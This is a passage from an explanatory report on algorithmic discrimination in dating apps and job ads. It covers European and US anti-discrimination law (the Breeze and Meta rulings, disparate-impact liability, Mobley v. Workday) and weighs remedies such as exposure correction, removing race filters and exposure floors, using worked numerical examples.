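The Institute went further in February 2025, when it ruled that Meta had unlawfully discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Facebook users in the Netherlands. The campaign groups Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the case. Global Witness had found that Facebook showed ads for mechanic jobs mainly to men and receptionist jobs mainly to women, in line with the advertisement experiments described earlier. Women made up 79% of the audience for the ads for pre-school jobs, according to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*.

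Meta told CNN in 2023 that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European human rights body rules Facebook algorithms enable gender discrimination*. That policy does not control whom Meta's own delivery algorithm selects from the audience advertisers are allowed to target.

As in the Breeze opinion, the Institute treated the platform as a service, but the evidence was different. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the campaigners, the research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta then had to refute the presumption, and the Institute found that it had not. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to take measures to neutralise it. Dotto, reporting for CNN, also wrote that Meta should have monitored and adjusted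 the algorithm.

A duty to monitor would matter a lot for dating apps. Breeze chose to investigate itself, but a company that preferred not to look could say it knew of no disparity. The Meta ruling makes that a weak defence, at least in the Netherlands. A dating company could still argue that following its users' tastes is central to its service, whereas Meta had no similar reason to hide mechanics' jobs from women.

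### Monitoring ethnicity without recording it

Meta can check the sex of its audiences fairly easily because many users state it. A European dating app that wants to check for ethnic bias faces a legal obstacle, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. The GDPR does not include sex in its list of specially protected data.

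Explicit consent is one exception, so an app could ask users to volunteer their ethnicity for an audit. But those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If 200 of an app's 1,000 dark-skinned users volunteer, and most of them are pleased with the app and get plenty of matches, the audit would understate the disadvantage dark-skinned users face. Guessing ethnicity from names or photographs avoids the need for volunteers, but it adds errors, and the guesses can also count as protected data.

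The EU's AI Act, in its original form, created a narrow exception that let providers of high-risk systems process protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as limits on access and deletion afterwards. The high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, but not dating. An app like Breeze could therefore have a duty to correct ethnic bias without being able to use the exception to detect it.

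In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to AI systems outside the high-risk list, as part of the Digital Omnibus amendments. The amended Act has been in force since July 2026. Whether a dating app can rely on the exception depends on how much of that extension the adopted text kept, and on whether the app could do the audit without the data. A good purpose does not by itself make the processing lawful, so a company should settle both points before it starts collecting anyone's ethnicity.

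### The American retreat from disparate impact

While Dutch authorities were extending the theory of indirect discrimination to algorithms, the US government was trying to abandon its equivalent, disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aimed to eliminate this liability as far as possible in every context, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop the theory in their civil rights work.

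In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. These included the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, which were still in effect at the time. The Office read each stage of a disparate-impact claim in the employer's favour, but did not call for Title VII's disparate-impact provisions to be struck down.

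| Stage of a claim | What the statute requires | How the Office reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's case | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The worker must isolate the practice and prove that it, rather than outside factors, caused the gap |
| Employer's defence | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose |
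| Worker's reply | The employer refuses an alternative with less impact | The alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account |

The last row shows how far this reading is from Dutch law. If this reading applied to dating, the method that arranged 970 dates instead of 1,000 would not help dark-skinned users' case, because it is slightly less effective. A Dutch court could weigh the loss of 30 dates against the harm the existing method did.

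The Office mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who would have been promoted. The Office therefore wants disparate impact used only to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination.

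This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, the 1971 case about high school diplomas that established disparate-impact liability. The Supreme Court held that the employer's requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote this kind of liability into the statute in 1991. The Office answers that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's history of segregation. But the Office's reading would still remove much of the protection against predictive systems, which can disadvantage a group through a bad target or proxy even when nobody intended it.

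The Office keeps the rule on customer preference, stating in a footnote that basing employment decisions on the racial preferences of clients, customers or coworkers is intentional race discrimination. It does not discuss systems that learn those preferences from data. Suppose a staffing agency ranks workers by how likely clients are to accept them, and clients accept fewer black workers. The footnote would clearly apply if a manager lowered black workers' scores for this reason. But if a model lowered them using proxies for race and nobody at the agency noticed, workers would have trouble proving intent and might need the disparate-impact claim that the Office wants to restrict.

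Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* notes that the opinion is not law and that private disparate-impact claims remain available unless courts decide otherwise. Former leaders of the EEOC called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stops testing its hiring software because the government has lost interest could still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant.

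*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known lawsuit of this kind. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs after applying through Workday's software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, because a different statute covers it and the Constitution restricts age classifications less strictly than racial ones. Its arguments therefore threaten Mobley's race claim more than the age claim.

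Some states have tried to regulate algorithms directly. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 and have remained under pressure to revise it, so companies should check the current text.

### Which of these rules could reach a dating app

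European law on services poses the most direct legal risk to a dating app that shows one ethnic group less often. The Dutch statute implements EU directives, and the Court of Justice has said that the scope of the relevant directive must not be read narrowly. Equality bodies in other member states could therefore follow the Breeze opinion, though they are not obliged to.

Most of the American rules concern something else.

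| Rule | What it covers | Could it reach an app's rankings? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Equal Treatment Act | Goods and services | Yes, as in the Breeze case |
| Title VII, including *Diaz* and Mobley's race claim | Employment | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Sale and rental of homes | No |
| Executive Order 14281 | Federal agencies' policy | Only by making federal action less likely |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Decisions about jobs, housing, credit, healthcare and similar matters | No, since dating is not on its list |

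A claim against an American dating app would more likely rely on state laws about businesses open to the public. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court allowed a lawsuit over Tinder openly charging users aged 30 and over more for its premium service. The California law generally requires intentional discrimination, so a user whose profile rarely appears because of other people's likes would have a much weaker case. A federal law from 1866 bans racial discrimination in contracts, which could include an app's terms of service, but it also requires proof of intent.

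These intent requirements create a risk for companies that try to fix the problem. If an American app raised black users' rankings because of their race, a white user could argue that this was intentional discrimination under the 1866 law, which also protects white people. The company could answer that it was only removing a bias in its own system, which is what the Institute told Breeze to do. *Ricci* suggests that an American court would want strong evidence of the original bias before accepting that answer. A company that changed its rankings without using anyone's race, for instance by showing more profiles at random, would face less legal risk.

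## Choosing whether to reproduce, weaken or counteract the preference

A dating company that finds a racial gap in its recommendations has options besides serving users' racial preferences or forbidding them. In *Debiasing Desire*, Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018) argue that an app's design can change who contacts whom without overriding users' choices. They suggest changing the search and filter tools, the matching algorithm, and the rules and messages about how users should behave.

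Their claim holds for the final decision, because no app can make Ann like Ben. It is less certain for the earlier steps. Ann has limited time, and an app that fills her list with people she will turn down uses up some of it. The remedies differ a lot in whose time they use and how much of it.

### Follow preferences without adding to them

The mildest remedy removes only the part of the gap that the app adds. The company corrects each profile's likes for past exposure, as described earlier, and predicts each user's likes from her own behaviour instead of ranking profiles by general popularity.

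Suppose the app in the 90/10 example makes ten suggestions a day and users prefer their own group. If it puts the most popular profiles first, everybody sees ten A profiles. On average, A users like five of them and B users like two. If it ranks profiles by each viewer's own preferences, A users still like five, and B users see B profiles and like five as well. Each B user goes from appearing on no lists to appearing on ten a day, while the average A user appears on ten instead of eleven. That is a very small loss for A users, and no user had asked for the extra skew that ranking by popularity created.

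The company could still set the wrong target. When profiles are shown at random, 78% of B users' likes go to A profiles. If the app filled B users' lists in that proportion, they would like only 2.7 of their ten suggestions. A personal ranking exaggerates B users' leaning towards their own group, but it also shows them more people they like.

Correcting for past exposure requires no data on ethnicity, which is an advantage in Europe, where the law restricts such data. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that eliminating popularity bias would also eliminate whatever discrimination it causes. They describe a method by Bin Xia and co-authors that gives priority to users whom the algorithm predicts will rarely match. Since the method ignores ethnicity, only part of the benefit reaches the disadvantaged group. Suppose 200 of an app's 1,000 users appear on two lists a day, 60 of them from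 B, and the app raises all 200 to five lists. This takes 600 of the 10,000 daily places, and 180 of them go to B, an average of 1.8 more per user across the whole group. Most research on popularity bias concerns films and news, so it is unclear how well such methods work in dating.

A company can also try to change who joins. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have kept away some Muslims who don't drink, and it now lets users choose another place. If B grew from 10% to 20% of users in the example, a B user would match with 8.2% of randomly paired people instead of 6.1%. Recruiting more B users would not help under a racial hierarchy, because they would also prefer A profiles.

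The random-profile test described earlier would reveal a failed correction. Under a hierarchy, the correction can work as designed and still change nothing, because even an accurate ranking leaves out B profiles. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that the Breeze opinion leaves it unclear whether an app may reproduce its users' preferences even if it doesn't amplify them.

### Act only on what users have asked for

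An app can honour a user's stated racial preference but stop inferring one from her likes. Leaving race out of the data won't prevent that inference, because likes act as a proxy for race. The app could instead rank each profile by how far its predicted like rate exceeds the average for its own group, so that the most promising profiles from each group appear together. To do this, the company needs to know the ethnicity of the people on the profiles.

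This makes the app easier to understand, because a user knows what she asked for and can change it. It would also have given the Coffee Meets Bagel users who complained something closer to the variety they expected. People who have a preference but don't state it get worse suggestions. In the 90/10 example, an A user who says nothing would like about 4.7 of her ten suggestions instead of 5, but a B user who says nothing would like only 2.3. The question therefore has to be easy to find and answer, particularly for minority users who want to meet people from their own group.

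A stated preference can also be less precise than the behaviour it replaces. Someone who would like one in five B profiles stops seeing any if he ticks a box for A only, unless the app treats his answer as a matter of degree. A company can check how closely answers and behaviour agree before relying on the answers. Anderson, Goel and colleagues (2014) compared the racial preferences that more than 250,000 American users of Yahoo Personals stated with the profiles they clicked on, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014).

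One sign of failure would be that users who said race didn't matter keep passing over the new suggestions for months. Another would be a jump in the number of users who state a racial preference, which would suggest that the change is encouraging people to exclude others.

### Change what users see first

Most swiping apps show a photograph first, so users react to a face before they read anything. On their simulated dating site, Ma and Gajos had some participants read a person's answers to questions before seeing the name and photograph. Among people who said race didn't matter, the average bias towards white profiles fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.2. Participants liked more profiles of both races, 65% of black profiles instead of 58% and 66% of white profiles instead of 62%.

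The improvement came from men, whose bias fell from 9 points to 3, because women had shown none on average. The median time participants spent rose from 13.9 to 15.0 seconds. Ma and Gajos warn that people enjoy swiping through pictures more than reading, so a real app might lose some of its users' attention.

Another version of the site let participants decide, showed them how well the person matched their stated wishes, and asked them to decide again. This did not significantly reduce the bias, and neither did combining it with the new order. Ma and Gajos suggest that the combination may have been too tedious or demanding. The reconsidering version may still have had a small benefit that went undetected, because its estimated effect was also towards less bias and only about half as many people tried it as tried the new order.

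Ma and Gajos's figures don't establish their further conclusion that the redesign doesn't affect people who said race was important to them. The new order lowered the odds of a choice favouring the white profile by an estimated 23% in this group, compared with 22% among men who said race didn't matter. Only the second estimate was statistically significant, but the first came from fewer than half as many participants.

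The experiment's profiles contained only answers to neutral questions, whereas real profile text can reveal ethnicity. Changing the order can't help people whose profiles the app never shows, although fairer likes should gradually improve the data the app learns from. To see whether the effect lasts, a company would have to track replies and dates as well as likes. The redesign has only postponed the gap if users scroll straight to the photograph, or if the gap reappears when they decide whom to meet.

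Labels and rules can change behaviour too. *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018) describes an experiment in which OkCupid told users they were highly compatible with people its algorithm had rated as bad matches. These users were more likely to have successful exchanges than users who weren't told this. The experiment shows that suggestion can affect how users interact, though a company could hardly deceive its users permanently.

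Hornet, a gay dating app, bars users from mentioning race or racial preferences in their profiles. 9Monsters, a Japanese one, sorts users into nine kinds of monster, which Hutson and colleagues think may help users look past race. Ma and Gajos note that the monsters correspond to weight and height, so the app may draw attention to other physical traits instead. *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* (Hutson, 2019) describes a badge on DaddyHunt that shows a user is open to dating someone of any HIV status. A similar badge for race would not restrict anyone, but people who already date across racial lines would be most likely to use it.

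### Remove the race filter

Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, found that nine of the eleven American dating platforms they checked in 2022 had a race filter, which three of the nine offered only to paying users. The other two, Tinder and MeetMe, had none.

Hutson and colleagues, like Bedi, oppose these filters, and they add that filtering keeps users from meeting people they might have liked. They also cite research in which men who used dating platforms heavily found sexual racism more acceptable, though men who already found it acceptable may have used the platforms more.

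Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021), in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, tested the proposal in a simulation that starts with 300 people, adds four a day, and runs for about five and a half years. Everyone belongs to one of two races and is attracted only to the opposite sex. Users filter for the trait they care about most, look at up to 30 profiles or messages a day, and contact some of the people they find. A couple counts as long-term after 7 rounds online and 30 offline.

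At each step, a person agrees to continue with probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + t))

Here t grows with the time the couple has spent together, and s is a score from −1 to 1 for how well the other person's traits fit. Suppose Ann gives race 40% of the weight, and a man suits her perfectly in every other way. If he is of her race, s is 1 and she says yes to a first message 73% of the time. If he isn't, s is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and she says yes 55% of the time. Good and bad experiences then shift her preferences slightly, and so do the norms of the site and the society around it.

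When Ionescu and colleagues removed the race filter and kept the others, the interracial share of long-term relationships rose from 10.5% to 18.3%, but the total number of long-term relationships fell by almost 20%. If there had been 1,000 long-term relationships before the change, 105 would have been interracial, compared with about 146 out of 800 afterwards. That is about 40 more interracial couples and about 240 fewer same-race ones. The share of time people spent in offline relationships also fell, from 24.2% to 19.0%.

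Milder changes had smaller effects. When a search for one race also returned people who had left their race blank, the interracial share rose by 3.4 points, with much less effect on users' satisfaction. Holding the site's norm fixed so that race carried no weight added 4 points, but less than 3 if the filter had already been removed. Giving users more traits to filter by added 2 to 3 points and restored some of the lost satisfaction, but reduced the number of relationships. The added traits helped noticeably only if they appeared on profiles and people wanted a partner who shared them.

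These numbers depend on the preferences that Ionescu and colleagues assumed, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size. Removing the filter helped less when other traits revealed a person's race, as they often do on real profiles. The simulation also left out matching algorithms, so its results apply best to sites where people search profiles themselves and provide little evidence about an app that chooses ten profiles for each user.

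Anderson and colleagues doubt that a change of this kind is enough. They think giving people of different races more opportunities to interact would not necessarily reduce same-race pairing, because part of it comes from individual preferences. The simulation can't settle this disagreement with Hutson and colleagues, because its designers had to assume how strong people's preferences are and how easily they change.

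Marriage data give each side some support. Hwang and colleagues compared how often people searched online for each dating platform, by state and year, with census survey data on marriages from 2008 to 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches for Tinder, which has no race filter, was associated with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in the share of marriages between people of the same race. That share fell by about 3 points overall in the period. But the lack of a filter may not be the reason, because Tinder also has an unusually large number of users. Searches for eHarmony, which sells a race filter, were associated with a fall of 0.4 points, while searches for Match.com and Zoosk, which also offer one, were associated with a rise of 0.5.

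Hwang and colleagues also surveyed people about their past relationships and compared the partners each person had met online with those they had met offline. In densely populated areas, meeting online was associated with more interracial relationships, except among people with a strong same-race preference. Using a race filter made no difference for that group, as Anderson and colleagues would expect. In sparsely populated areas, people with a strong same-race preference were more likely to meet a same-race partner online only if they used a race filter. Removing the filter would therefore probably hurt these people most, and they could include black users in mostly white towns who want a black partner.

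Grindr's experience shows some of the practical difficulties. The gay dating app let subscribers filter by ethnicity, and subscriptions cost from £15.99 a month, according to PinkNews' *Grindr finally drops its much-reviled ethnicity filter* (2020). On 1 June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the company announced that its next release would remove the filter. Waite's *Grindr still hasn't removed its ethnicity filter, despite promises* (2020) reported that it was still there on 27 June, after five updates. Inverse's *Grindr said it wouldn't allow filtering by ethnicity but still does* (2020) found that users disagreed about whether filtering by ethnicity was racist.

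Lim (2020), in *Grindr is deleting its 'ethnicity filter', but racism is still rife*, thinks the filter helped create a culture in which users felt free to express racism. Grindr had already banned phrases such as "No Asians" from profiles. Clarke-Oliver, who had received racist abuse on the app, argued in the magazine *Attitude* that removing the filter could put minority users at greater risk of abuse. This concern is reasonable because a hostile user who can no longer hide black men's profiles may insult them instead, and black users lose a way of avoiding him. There seems to be no published study of how messages, matches or abuse changed after Grindr removed the filter, so its decision is not evidence that removing filters works.

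A company that removes its filter should check whether minority users report more abuse or get fewer matches, and whether users start filtering by religion, language or neighbourhood instead. If B profiles appear on more lists but get no more likes, users are rejecting the same people one step later.

### Guarantee exposure or mix the lists

A floor guarantees a person or group a minimum number of appearances. Mixing goes further by setting the make-up of everyone's list. South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination* reports that Hutson and colleagues suggest adjusting algorithms so that race counts for less and users branch out from their usual choices. Mixing in proportion to population is a strong form of this, since it gives every user nine A profiles and one B profile a day.

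The table compares four ways of making ten suggestions a day in an app with 900 A users and 100 B users. "Likes" is the number of those suggestions that the average user would like, and "lists" is the number of lists each B user appears on.

| How the app fills the lists | Likes by an A / B user, same-group preference | B user's lists, same-group preference | Likes by an A / B user, hierarchy | B user's lists, hierarchy |
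|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 5.0 / 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 0 |
| Viewer's likeliest first | 5.0 / 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 0 |
| Mixed in proportion to population | 4.7 / 2.3 | 10 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 10 |
| One B profile on each A user's list only | 4.7 / 5.0 | 19 | 4.7 / 5.0 | 9 |

When users prefer their own group, replacing personal rankings with mixed lists to help the minority harms it more than the majority. An A user's likes fall by 6% (from 5.0 to 4.7) and a B user's by 54% (from 5.0 to 2.3). Mixing barely changes an A user's list, because most people are in A, but it replaces nine of the ten profiles on a B user's list. B users gain no exposure, since they already appeared on ten lists.

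The loss in matches is even larger. If every suggestion is mutual, so that Ann sees Ben whenever Ben sees Ann, a B user's matches fall from 2.5 a day to 0.6 and an A user's from 2.5 to 2.3.

Under a hierarchy, mixing looks much better. Everyone loses 6% of their likes, but B users go from appearing on no lists to appearing on ten. With mutual suggestions, a B user can expect about 0.9 matches a day, compared with none under a personal ranking.

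Applying a floor only to A users' lists avoids making B users' own suggestions worse. Under a hierarchy, it brings B users' exposure close to parity, and A users lose 6% of their likes. When users prefer their own group, it puts each B user on 19 lists a day and each A user on nine. A European company would have more trouble defending the floor as a correction in that case, because B users already had equal exposure without it.

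When users prefer their own group, this floor alone also produces no matches between A and B users. Nine A users see each B user every day, and on average 1.8 of them like her, but her own list contains only B profiles, so she can't like them back. To make matches possible, the app has to show her the people who liked her. If they replace 1.8 of her usual suggestions, she likes about 4.5 of her ten instead of 5, a loss of 11%, and gets about 0.4 matches a day with A users. If the app adds them to the ten, she loses only the time it takes to look at them.

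A company without ethnicity data could use a method by Pizzato and Silvestrini, which de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe. The method makes all suggestions mutual, so if every active user gets ten a day, each also appears on ten lists. But it doesn't control whose lists those are, so under a hierarchy the algorithm could pair A users with each other first and leave B users to each other. The B users would still appear on ten lists a day but get only 0.4 matches. Requiring a B profile on every A user's list would prevent this, but because suggestions are mutual, it would also fill nine places on each B user's list with A profiles, as mixing does.

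An exposure floor has failed if B users appear more often without getting more replies and dates, or if they report more abuse. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that a company may satisfy a fixed measure of discrimination without reducing the underlying harm. A company can easily meet an exposure target, for example, by showing profiles to people who will never like them.

### A decision procedure

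A company can work through the options in this order and stop when the remaining gap is one it can justify.

1. Run the random-profile test. If ordinary lists are more skewed than users' likes in the test, correct the ranking first, except where the skew gives minority users more of the people they like. A company that can't collect ethnicity data can still correct for past exposure.
2. Use the like rates from the test to tell a same-group preference from a hierarchy. If users mainly prefer their own group, leave minority users' lists alone. If there is a hierarchy, expect better predictions to achieve little.
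3. Compare what users say with what they like. If many people who state no preference get lists of one race, give a random half of them lists that ignore the inferred preference, and see whether they get as many dates.
4. Test a new profile order in a randomised trial, with separate results for men and women, and continue the trial until users have had time to meet.
5. Before removing a race filter, find out which groups use it, where they live, and whether they use it to find their own group or to avoid another. Remove it in a few regions first, and count matches and reports of abuse for each group.
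6. Set a floor if minority users still get little exposure and say they want more. Apply it to the majority's lists, and show minority users the people who liked them.
7. Mix everybody's lists only if a trial shows that minority users get more matches as a result. This is plausible under a hierarchy, but when users prefer their own group, the example predicts that minority users would lose three-quarters of their matches.
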